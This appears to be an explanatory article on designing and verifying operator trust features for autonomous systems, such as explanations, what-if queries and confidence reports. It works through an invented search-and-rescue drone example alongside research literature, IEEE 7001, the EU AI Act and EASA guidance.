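# Specifying and verifying features that support operator trust in autonomous systems

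## What these features are and what they are meant to achieve

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a delegated task without continuous outside control. The *operator* is the person who directs or supervises it while it works. Operators must repeatedly choose whether to accept, check or overrule the machine's decisions, usually without knowing how it reached them. Engineers add trust-supporting features to give operators grounds for that choice. These features let the system explain what it did, answer questions about what it would do in other circumstances, or report how likely its plan is to succeed.

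Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of the field, calls these features "assurances" and defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. This definition includes many properties and behaviours that nobody designed to affect trust. Lowering trust can also be the aim, as when a confidence report of 40 per cent makes the operator hesitate.

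### The drone example

The following sections all use the same invented example, with invented numbers. One supervisor, at a ground station on the edge of a search area, oversees four search-and-rescue drones looking for a missing hiker. Each drone flies a route over its own sector and carries an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. Planning software tracks wind, battery charge, ground covered and possible sightings, and sometimes proposes a route change, such as moving Drone 2 from a ridge to search a ravine. The supervisor accepts or rejects each proposal, and the drone stays on its existing route until she accepts a change.

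Some of the planner's proposals are right and some are wrong, so it would not be sensible for the supervisor to accept them all or refuse them all. The planner can work out four battery budgets, which she cannot do in her head. But she knows that a ground team walked the ravine an hour ago, and the planner has no record of it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain of the outcome and stands to lose by it. Earlier writers had called trust an expectation, a willingness to become vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish these using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and *reliance*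 as the behaviour that can follow, in which the operator accepts, checks or overrides the system's choice.

Trust and reliance differ often enough to matter. The supervisor may trust the planner and still reject a proposal because she is on the radio to a ground team and has no time to look at it. She may also distrust the planner and accept its proposal because four drones are too many to route by hand. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. Trust and reliance therefore need separate measures, such as a questionnaire in which supervisors rate their trust and a log of the proposals they accept.

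*Overreliance* means accepting the system's choice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

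A single score for correct decisions doesn't show whether a supervisor's errors came from accepting wrong proposals or rejecting right ones. Suppose the planner makes 100 proposals, 90 of them right. A supervisor who accepts 80 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones decides correctly 85 times. If the explanations are so fluent that she accepts everything, she decides correctly 90 times but lets through all ten mistakes. If one of those mistakes sends a drone away from the hiker, the second result is worse despite its higher score.

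Designers should aim for *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that rises and falls with what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See describe mismatches between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the planner's proposals work out 95 per cent of the time in still air and half the time in gusting wind, and the supervisor is about equally comfortable with both, her resolution is poor even if her trust is right on average. Specificity concerns whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. For example, she might believe the battery forecasts, doubt the thermal sightings, and doubt them more once the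 sun has warmed the rocks.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and some of the experiments they review suggest that information about a system's limits can help. Pilots who knew that a predictor of aircraft positions was only partly reliable calibrated their trust better and divided their attention sensibly between the predictor and the raw data. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew of the fault beforehand, so an operator who knows where a system fails can keep using the rest of it.

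### Trustworthiness

An operator's trust in a system is distinct from the system's *trustworthiness*, which is its fitness for people to depend on, whatever anyone feels about it. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that users may fail to trust a trustworthy system because they cannot assess what it can do, and that they may also trust a system that does not deserve it.

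The definition most useful for specifying features comes from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses. Tate, who objects to all talk of "building in" trust, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what its makers intend it to do.
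2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

The condition about people is easy to leave out. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes needs its occupant to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Such a car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time, because people are very bad at monitoring a task that does not otherwise engage them. Trust-supporting features address this condition. An explanation may make the supervisor better at using Drone 2, even though it does not make the drone fly any better. On Tate's definition, the supervisor's ability to use the drone well is part of what makes it trustworthy.

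Others have reached a similar view. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts effective performance first, but also lists humans' ability to understand and control a system, and the system's ability to report problems it cannot handle, as requirements for trustworthiness. Máté and colleagues, after a search that yielded 128 works, divide trustworthiness into two pillars, "ability" and "assessability". Assessability is how far the people concerned can evaluate the system's behaviour and justify their confidence in it. They found no widely accepted scheme that sets out trustworthiness characteristics for autonomous systems and ways to measure them. Requirements for explanations fall under assessability, for which the measures they collected were less standardised than those for ability.

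### Five kinds of feature

The table shows each feature at work in the drone search.

| Feature | Sample question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a past action | Why did Drone 3 turn back at 14:10? | Wind over its sector reached 14 metres per second. Its limit is 12. |
| Contrastive explanation | Why send Drone 2 to the ravine instead of Drone 4? | Drone 4 is closer, but its battery would allow 6 minutes of searching there. Drone 2's would allow 15. |
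| What-if query | What happens if Drone 2 stays on the ridge? | It finishes the ridge at 14:40. No drone searches the ravine until 15:20, after a battery change. |
| Confidence report | How likely is Drone 2 to finish the ravine on its present battery? | About 80 per cent. |
| Display of intentions | What will Drone 2 do next? | A line on the map: enter the ravine at 14:30, search uphill, start for home at 14:45. |

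A plain "why" doesn't specify what puzzled the supervisor about Drone 3. The supervisor might want to know why it turned back at all, why it did so at 14:10, or why it came home when it could have landed and waited. A contrastive question makes this clear by naming the alternative, which philosophers and computer scientists call the *foil*. With Drone 4 as the foil, the answer has to cite a difference between the two drones and can leave out facts that are equally true of both.

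A supervisor can use a what-if query to ask what would follow from an order they have not given, as in the table's example. A good answer needs a forecast of wind, batteries and flying times. The supervisor can also ask about a drone's own rules of behaviour, which its makers ought to know exactly, with a query such as "What would Drone 2 do if it lost its radio link?"

A confidence report is unclear unless it specifies the event it refers to. "80 per cent confident" could refer to reaching the ravine, searching all of it, or finding the hiker there. Israelsen uses a scenario similar to the drone search, in which an unmanned ground vehicle tries to escape a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The operator does not know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can question it, make its stance more aggressive or more conservative, and approve or reject its plan. The sample assurances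 are a stated probability that the plan will succeed and a warning that the mission is not going as expected.

Unlike the other features, a display of intentions does not require the operator to ask for it. "Intentions" here means only the system's planned next actions, not what Lee and See call "purpose", which is the use the designers had in mind. Lee and See count purpose as one basis of trust, alongside "performance" (what the automation does, and its record of doing it) and "process" (how it works). Explanations mostly give information about process, and confidence reports give information about expected performance. Any information the operator gets about purpose comes from training.

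The Department of Defense lists explaining behaviour to people in real time and communicating likely future actions among the circumstances that make the teaming of humans and autonomous systems harder to test.

### What the operator can do with an answer

The value of an answer depends on whether it arrives before, during or after the action. The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a *human in the loop*, the system recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes when something looks wrong, as when an operator monitors warehouse robots and can shut them down. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts without oversight.

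The drone supervisor is in the loop when the planner proposes a route change. Every feature in the table is useful to her then, because the answers she gets can still change what happens. She can ask why the planner picked Drone 2 over Drone 4 and what will happen if she refuses, and then refuse. But Drone 2 uses up battery over the ridge while she reads, so a two-minute answer may not be worth the delay.

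Once she accepts, the drone flies the new route by itself and she is on the loop, where doing nothing counts as consent. A display of intentions and a confidence report that updates help most here. The display shows her a bad move before the drone makes it, and a fall in confidence from 80 to 40 per cent shows her which of four drones to look at. Features that give information only when asked help less, because she may not know there is anything to ask. A supervisor of four drones always has several tasks. Lee and See review experiments in which people who had several tasks and highly reliable automation did badly at detecting its failures, while people whose only task was to monitor caught almost all of them. The pattern held with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults.

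The operator can't intervene in some actions. A drone swerves around a power line in a fraction of a second, and a drone that has lost its radio link flies home automatically. No answer can help her during either action. Beforehand, she can ask what Drone 2 would do if it lost its link in the ravine, and then set tighter limits or keep it out of there. Afterwards, an explanation of the swerve can help her decide whether to fly that drone near the power line again.

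A single system may move between all three levels during a mission. The Department of Defense tells testers to cover these transitions as well as cases where the design relies on a human to intervene and nobody does.

### Four links from answer to outcome

These features work only by way of the operator. For one of them to improve a search, four things have to hold:

- **Truth.** The answer matches how the system really decides and behaves. This match is the answer's *fidelity*.
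- **Understanding.** The operator takes the answer to mean what it means.
- **Reliance.** The operator relies on the system more appropriately, accepting more of its right choices or fewer of its wrong ones.
- **Mission.** The mission goes better as a result.

Each link can fail while the one before it holds. (Luck can also run the other way. A false explanation may persuade the supervisor to accept a proposal that happens to be right, so a successful search is weak evidence that the answers were true.)

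An accurate answer can still be useless or misleading. If the planner weighs thirty factors and the answer lists them all with their weights, the supervisor learns nothing from it. She may also misread "80 per cent" as the chance that the hiker is in the ravine. Lee and See argue that the best-performing automation sometimes needs algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and that in some circumstances a simpler, less capable system may serve better because people can judge when to rely on it. They leave open how much interface design and training could reduce this trade-off.

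An operator may understand the system's answer and still rely on the system as she did before, or less appropriately. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the automation tend towards manual control. One more accurate answer may not change that. Operators can also respond to an answer's presentation rather than its content. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Israelsen assumes that no effect on a user's trust can force the user to act in a particular way, so a designer can specify the system's answers but not the operator's decisions.

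Finally, reliance can improve without improving the mission. The supervisor might judge route changes better than before but spend so long on them that she misses a warm shape on Drone 4's camera. Tate gives a medical example in which AI systems for reading images helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical use, the systems raised costs without improving detection rates, and in some cases patients did worse. These systems were detection aids, not explanations, so the example applies only to the later links. Tate attributes the failure to a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment. This explanation is plausible, but the study he cites for the effect dates from 2008 and the clinical results from 2015, so it is not a finding about this failure.

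Two kinds of testing cover these links. *Verification* checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* checks that it serves the operator's real need. The Department of Defense wants validation done in the most realistic environment achievable. Verification covers truth, since a tester can compare the 12-metre limit in Drone 3's explanation with the limit in the flight software, or run the planner with Drone 2 held on the ridge and see what it does. Understanding can fall under either. Testing it is verification if a requirement states that nine supervisors in ten must be able to say, after reading an answer, what would have changed the proposal, though the test needs people as well as software. Reliance and mission fall mainly under validation, because a feature can meet its full specification without improving the supervisor's decisions or the search.

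According to Tate, an explanation is useful when it improves appropriate reliance. The only other use he allows is to make regulators and other interested parties more confident in the claims of an assurance case, the written argument that a system is fit for a stated use. An explanation that serves only this second purpose may never appear on the supervisor's screen.

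## Choosing features from the decisions operators make

An engineering team can think of dozens of explanations, queries and displays that an operator might like, but it has the resources to build and check only a few, and the operator has time to read even fewer. Laws and standards determine some of these choices. For the rest, the team can list the operator's decisions, work out what she must know or predict to make each one well, and look for the way to provide it that takes the least time and effort.

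The drone supervisor decides whether to accept a route change, whether to call back a drone already on its way, whether to send a ground team to a thermal sighting, and how tight to set the drones' limits before launch. Each decision needs different information. Before she sends a ground team, she needs to know how often sun-warmed rock looks like a person on the thermal camera. To call a drone back in time, she needs to know where it is going next.

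An explanation often takes more effort than other ways of supplying such facts. The supervisor can learn a fixed fact, such as a wind limit of 12 metres per second, in training. A fact she needs all the time, such as remaining battery, belongs on a permanent display. Sometimes a design change removes the need to know a fact. If every drone turns for home while it still has enough charge to get there, she doesn't have to work out the point of no return. Queries and explanations suit facts that vary from case to case and that she needs only sometimes. Their answers have to be checked for accuracy, and reading them takes some of her attention.

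### Asking the operators

Designers seldom know the operators' work well enough to fill in such a list alone. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs federally funded research centres, has published a method for finding out. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, sort the research on how people work with automation into ten themes. Three of them recur throughout this field:

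- **Observability:** the operator can see what the system is doing and how it reaches its results.
- **Predictability:** she can tell what it will do next.
- **Directability:** she can redirect it, stop it or take over.

The other themes are calibrated trust, directing attention, exploring alternative solutions, adapting to the unexpected, maintaining shared assumptions, presenting information, and the design process. Under each theme, McDermott and colleagues list general requirements that a team can adapt to its own system. Two of these call for what-if queries, one to let people explore the outcomes of different solutions and the other to let them guide the automation's planning.

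To adapt the list, the team interviews at least three to five people in each role that will use the system. Each interview takes about 90 minutes. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system, then asks what the person's main tasks are, which are mentally hardest, and where the current automation falls short. If there is time, the interviewer also asks about a particularly difficult incident.

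The interviewer spends the remaining hour on the Knowledge Audit, an existing interview technique that McDermott and colleagues adapted for this purpose. The interviewer asks for short, concrete examples instead of general knowledge, such as a time when the system confused the person, conditions in which it gives unreliable information, and early signs that things are going wrong. The interviewer also asks what would worry the person most if a newcomer took over the job. A search supervisor might reply that a newcomer wouldn't realise the planner has no record of what ground teams report by radio, which gives a designer much more to work with than a request for "transparency".

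The team then labels each statement with no more than two or three of the themes and turns the statements into requirements or user stories, which describe who wants something and why. In interviews about an army planning tool, people said they would like to see the assumptions behind an automated result. In the matching user story, the user wants access to the assumptions and inputs behind automated recommendations. A team can also start with a general requirement and use the interviews to make it specific. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that the operator can redirect the system's tasks becomes two controls, one to change the scan pattern and one to intervene when the telescope starts to close its dome.

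The themes can also help find gaps in an existing system. McDermott and colleagues tried them on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling many unmanned vehicles at once. Its progress bar did well on observability. But when the system started a manoeuvre by itself, the manoeuvre just appeared in a list, and the operator had to investigate why. Operators also couldn't see why the system had failed to meet a preference they had set. To close these gaps, the system would need to explain a manoeuvre when it starts one, and explain a missed preference when it misses one.

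The method has several weaknesses for choosing features. McDermott and colleagues do not intend the Knowledge Audit to cover every decision an operator makes, so the team still needs its own list of decisions. When a team is short of time, McDermott and colleagues suggest concentrating on the themes with the most statements, or on those the team expects to matter most. But the number of statements reflects what interviewees talked about, which may not be where operators make mistakes. The interviewees are also imagining a system they have never used. The process ends in a list of requirements, with no step for checking whether an hour of training would work as well. The research behind the general requirements is also ageing, since McDermott and colleagues searched the literature in 2016 and 2017.

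### Checking what an answer contains

Once the team has identified a decision, it needs to determine what information the operator should see. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides this information into three levels. The report adapts them from engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The table applies the levels to the proposal to move Drone 2.

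| Level | Information | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | It is searching the ridge. The planner proposes that it enter the ravine at 14:30. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | The planner has no record of a search in the ravine. The battery allows 15 minutes there. |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | The drone starts for home at 14:45. The chance that it finishes the ravine first is about 80 per cent. |

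The levels work as a checklist. They make it obvious, for example, when a proposal on the supervisor's screen lacks a projected outcome. But Chen and colleagues do not think every decision needs every level. An operator who is short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also expect workload to rise with the amount of information, though the system can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

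In addition to the familiar errors of accepting a wrong suggestion and overriding a right one, Chen and colleagues include the case where an operator overrides a wrong suggestion but then makes a wrong adjustment of her own. For example, the supervisor may be right to keep Drone 2 out of the ravine but still send it somewhere worse. To avoid that, she needs what-if queries that show projections for her own alternatives as well as for the planner's proposal.

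The model doesn't help a team choose between decisions, and filling in all three levels for every decision will crowd the screen. The original model also covers only information flowing from the machine to the person, so the table has no place for what the supervisor knows about the ground team. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, proposes extending the model to transparency in both directions as machines become more like teammates.

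### Finding out who depends on whom

Interdependence analysis covers both directions from the start. It is part of Coactive Design, a method that roboticist Matthew Johnson developed with colleagues including Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis. They wanted robots to work more as people's teammates and less as remote-controlled tools or machines that act on their own. Slides on the theory from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC, 2017) define interdependence as the relationships that parties use to manage "required or opportunistic dependencies in joint activity". A dependency is required if one party cannot do the job without the other, and opportunistic if the other's help is useful but not necessary.

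To apply the idea to the route change, a designer can split the decision into tasks. For each task she asks who can do it, who could help, and what the two would have to observe, predict or direct for the help to work. Three of the tasks come out like this:

- **Working out battery budgets.** The planner can do this alone, and the supervisor can't improve on it. She needs only the result.
- **Knowing which ground people have covered.** The planner has the drones' tracks and the supervisor has the ground teams' radio reports, so neither has the full picture. She must be able to see the planner's record of searched ground (observability) and correct it (directability).
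- **Flying the new route.** The drone does this, but the supervisor may have to call it back if a helicopter enters the valley. She needs to know where it will be over the next few minutes (predictability) and needs a recall command (directability).

The analysis has identified two features other than explanations: a coverage map and a button that marks an area as searched. The button may help more than any explanation could, because it corrects the planner's record for all later proposals as well as the current one.

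A table for the whole search would have many rows, and the analysis doesn't rank them. Its entries are also the designer's judgements. If she wrongly assumes that a supervisor talking to three ground teams can also keep the coverage map up to date, the analysis will lead her to specify a button that nobody uses.

The three approaches complement each other fairly well. Interviews bring out the decisions and the awkward facts, interdependence analysis shows who holds each fact, and Chen's levels help check that an answer is complete. However, McDermott and colleagues took some of their general requirements from Chen's report and Johnson's work, so the agreement among the three on what operators need is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

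### Can designers build trust in?

All of these methods produce features. People disagree about whether features produce trust.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an engineering view that developers can and should build trust into a system. In the paper's example, a soldier drives one truck in a convoy where other trucks drive themselves, and needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. On the engineering view, developers should therefore put a what-if query into the original requirements, along with the ability to explain the answer in the soldier's own language, then build both and certify them through testing.

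The answer to a what-if query has to come from the planning software, and training the driver can't replace it. A team that leaves the query out of its requirements may find it expensive to add later. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* offers some experimental support for this approach, reporting that operators performed better with more transparent agents and saw them as more trustworthy. But the convoy example shows only that engineers can specify and test an answer, not that a soldier who gets it will trust the trucks or that his trust would be justified.

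Tate criticizes this step, arguing that a maker working alone can build durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch, but trust varies from person to person and changes with experience and with events outside the working relationship. People in different positions also need different grounds for trust. The explanation that best helps an operator rely on a system appropriately usually won't be the one that best satisfies a regulator. According to Tate, no existing method lets designers produce the right trust in advance, and they will often need a lot of trial and error with customers and users.

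Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides partly agree. Tate quotes Konaev and colleagues' summary of the engineering view as an example of talk about building trust into systems, but Konaev and colleagues call such features "necessary, but not sufficient". They also warn that trust built up in one team may not carry over when a new person joins it. Tate wants designers to think about human-machine teaming early, because later changes to training or the interface generally cannot make up for choices already fixed in hardware and software.

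The purpose of the features is still in dispute. If the purpose is trust, a feature works when trust goes up. Tate's test is appropriate reliance or justified confidence, which a feature can support even when trust goes down.

The purpose chosen for a feature affects how one interprets the experiments. Konaev and colleagues cite one in which people trusted a robotic mule less when it made errors, and displays meant to make the robot more transparent did not reduce the loss of trust. They take this as a sign that reliability may matter more than transparency. The displays failed if their purpose was to protect trust, but people should trust a robot less after it makes errors. A better test is whether the displays helped people rely on the mule less where it was likely to go wrong and as much as before elsewhere. Chen and colleagues likewise do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because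 more information about an unreliable system ought to lower trust.

Tate shows that designers cannot guarantee an operator's trust, but they may still be able to improve most operators' reliance. Similarly, road engineers can test whether a warning sign lowers average speeds, even though they cannot make any one driver slow down. Tate also argues mainly from definitions and examples, and does not compare operators who had explanations with operators who had none.

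His criterion is also awkward to use at the design stage. Nobody can tell whether an explanation has improved reliance until people have used it, and the team has to choose its features before then. The team can, however, list a feature's possible outputs beforehand and write down what the operator would do after each. If she would do the same thing in every case, the feature cannot improve that decision, and the team can drop it.

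### The route-change decision worked through

Suppose that at 14:25 the planner proposes to move Drone 2 from the ridge to the ravine. The supervisor needs five things to decide well.

| What she needs to know | Cheapest source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's wind limit | Training | It stays the same throughout the search. |
| Its remaining battery | Permanent display | She needs it for many decisions. |
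| Where people have already searched | Shared map that she can correct | She and the planner each hold part of the record. |
| What happens if she refuses | What-if query | The answer depends on four batteries and the wind, and changes by the minute. |
| Why the planner prefers the ravine | Explanation | The answer depends on the planner's own record and priorities. |

The what-if query is "What happens if Drone 2 stays on the ridge?" The answer is that it finishes the ridge at 14:40 and no drone searches the ravine until 15:20. Refusing therefore delays the ravine search by 50 minutes, which is a long time if the hiker is hurt and the temperature is falling. If the ravine search could have started at 14:45, she could have let Drone 2 finish the ridge with little delay. The query passes the test because the two answers would lead her to act differently.

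The explanation answers "Why the ravine instead of the rest of the ridge?" The foil is the route the drone is already flying. Suppose the answer is "No search of the ravine on record. Ridge 70 per cent covered." The supervisor knows that a ground team walked the ravine an hour ago, so she rejects the proposal and marks the ravine as searched. If the answer had cited a thermal sighting there from five minutes ago, the ground team's walk would count for much less, and she might well accept. The explanation is useful even with a shared map, because she will sometimes forget to update the map, and it has no place for some of what she knows, such as a phone call from a farmer who saw the hiker on the ridge at noon.

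A rough calculation shows how much the explanation could help. Ten of the planner's 100 proposals are wrong. Suppose six of those are wrong because the planner lacks a fact that the supervisor has. The explanation can then help her catch at most six mistakes. If it takes 20 seconds to read, she will spend about 33 minutes reading it for all 100 proposals. If only 30 of the proposals send a drone to a new area, and those 30 include all six mistakes, showing the explanation only for them cuts her reading time to ten minutes.

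The team should reject an overall confidence score beside each proposal, such as "Planner confidence: 92 per cent", even though it looks better than either of these features. The score takes a second to read and fits on any screen. Operators also ask for features like it, and one in the army planning-tool interviews asked for almost exactly this.

The planner computes the score from the same record that leaves out the ground team's search. The score can therefore be high for exactly the six proposals that the supervisor should refuse, and a high score may persuade her to accept them. The user story that McDermott and colleagues wrote from the interviews asked for confidence levels together with an explanation of the data behind them and of how the system calculated them. That explanation, which a score alone doesn't provide, could have revealed that the search was missing.

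A low score would be little better, because she still wouldn't know what to check. A tester would also have nothing to compare the score with, because it doesn't refer to a definite event. The other four wrong proposals might come from bad forecasts of wind or battery life. For those, the chance that Drone 2 finishes the ravine on its present battery is more useful, and a tester can compare it with what happens on real flights. The team can keep that figure as a candidate and leave out the overall score.

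## What standards and regulators already require

A team may have to supply some features whatever its list of decisions suggests, because a law or a contract asks for them. Five sets of documents bear most directly on what a system tells its operator:

- IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE
- the European Union's AI Act
- guidance and proposed rules from the EU's aviation safety agency
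- a US defence directive on autonomous weapons
- ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification on explainability

As of October 2026, none of these documents legally requires the maker of a civilian search drone to explain the drone's route changes. The IEEE and ISO documents are voluntary, the relevant parts of the AI Act do not apply yet, the aviation rules are still a proposal, and the directive covers only weapon systems. But a customer can write a voluntary standard into a contract, and the European rules may apply to products that engineers are designing now.

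### The IEEE transparency levels

IEEE 7001 covers autonomous systems of all kinds, including vehicles, care robots and medical software. It has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, sets out the user levels from the 2021 draft in a shortened version for robots. The drone examples are additions.

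| Level | What the maker supplies | In the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | "A drone turns back if the wind exceeds 12 metres per second." |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The supervisor raises the simulated wind and watches the drone turn back. |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, which explains the robot's previous action | "Wind over my sector reached 14 metres per second. My limit is 12." |
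| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | "If I lost my radio link, I would fly home." |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | |

Level 3 requires an explanation of recent behaviour, and level 4 requires an answer to a hypothetical question. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise those two levels the same way and describe level 5 as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. The user levels are not cumulative, so a maker can offer the simulation without the manual.

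IEEE (2022) published the final standard on 4 March 2022 and lets anyone read it for free. The American National Standards Institute's shop lists it as active, with no amendments.

An assessor awards a level if the required property is demonstrably present, regardless of how many questions the system can answer or how well it answers them. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a drone could comply with a good manual alone. Winfield and colleagues say that simply claiming compliance would be misleading, and that a maker should list the level reached for each group along with the evidence. For an invented robot teddy bear, they claim user levels 1 and 2 based on a parents' manual and an online visual guide.

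A team can also use the levels to write a specification. In another invented case, a company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses user levels 1 and 2. It leaves out levels 3 and 4 and records the reason, which is that the robot has only a few behaviours and uses lights and sounds to show which one is under way. The drone team couldn't give that reason, because the planner's proposals depend on the wind, four batteries and a changing record of searched ground.

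Even so, levels 3 and 4 don't quite match the two features the drone team chose. As the draft is worded, level 3 explains an action the robot has already taken, but the supervisor needs to know why the planner prefers the ravine before she agrees to the proposal. Level 4 describes what a drone would do in some situation, whereas she uses her what-if query to find out what will happen to the search if she refuses. A team could therefore build both IEEE functions and still leave her without either answer. Winikoff and colleagues add that the standard doesn't provide for contrastive questions or for the system's confidence.

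They also object that the draft leaves out veracity, meaning whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons. That is slightly unfair, because the draft defines transparency as a transfer of "honest" information, and Winfield and colleagues say that false or deceptive information cannot comply. But an assessor who only confirms that a "why" function is present won't discover whether its answers are false.

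One of Winikoff and colleagues' trials shows how easily this could happen. They asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and then explain its choices. It handled many types of question better than they expected, but they found no information on any steps taken to make its explanations reflect the real reasons. Their alternative is a scoresheet on which an assessor rates the reliability of explanations as low or high and records what makes them reliable. They gave a good rating to a simulated drone search whose explanations came directly from logs of the system's decisions. The scoresheet is a research proposal, and only they had used it when they published it.

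IEEE 7001's scale for accident investigators includes a record that a tester could use to check explanations. At level 2, the robot logs its sensor inputs, its users' commands and its own movements. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. With a level 4 log, a tester could compare Drone 3's stated reason for turning back with the logged reason. However, the standard's scales are independent, so a maker can claim level 3 on the scale for users without keeping a log. A drone team that adopts the standard should specify the "why" function and the log of reasons together.

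### The AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of such a product. Articles 13 and 14 contain the duties most relevant to trust-supporting features.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that explains its output. A provider that has built an explanation function must therefore describe it, but Article 13 doesn't expressly require providers to build one.

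Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

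Automation bias is close to what this field calls overreliance, so Article 14 comes closer than most rules to naming the error that explanations should help prevent. But it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency, and sets no limit on how many wrong outputs they may accept. A provider shows compliance through technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for many of the listed uses. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but lets the provider choose them. One drone maker might test how often supervisors accept bad proposals, while another might test only how often the thermal camera mistakes a rock for a person.

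Both articles will be binding law, but later than the original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons.

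If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A drone maker that regularly revises its planning software could therefore lose this exemption.

It is hard to say whether Articles 13 and 14 would apply to the search drones. The Act affects civil aviation products indirectly. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the EU's main aviation safety regulation, and the maker then follows those rules. That regulation generally excludes search-and-rescue flights that a public authority carries out or commissions, although a member state can choose to apply it. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency first response services. A planner that decides where rescuers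 go first might fall into that category, in which case the earlier date would apply.

Whether the planner counts as a "safety component" also depends on its stated purpose. The 2026 amendments narrow the term to exclude AI whose only purpose is something like user assistance or performance optimisation. A maker that sells the planner as a way to search more ground per battery could argue that it falls under this exclusion. The argument would fail for software meant to keep drones away from power lines. The team needs legal advice before it settles the requirements, because the classification affects both the deadline and the evidence it must collect.

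The Act's requirements will also reach makers of ground robots indirectly, through the machinery rules. The same amendments remove machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### Aviation guidance and the 2025 proposal

Guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the system's operators, which it places under human factors. For each output, the applicant decides whether the operator needs an explanation and, if so, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. The applicant also presents the explanation clearly, makes sure it is valid, and lets the operator ask for more. The guidance also calls for an indication of the system's confidence in its output.

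These objectives suit the drone search better than the IEEE levels do. A team applying them would ask whether the supervisor can spare 20 seconds to read why the planner prefers the ravine, whether she should see the reason before or after she has to answer, and whether a warning about a power line needs any explanation at the time. But the guidance gives no general figure for reading time or for how many operators must understand an answer, so the applicant has to propose and defend those figures.

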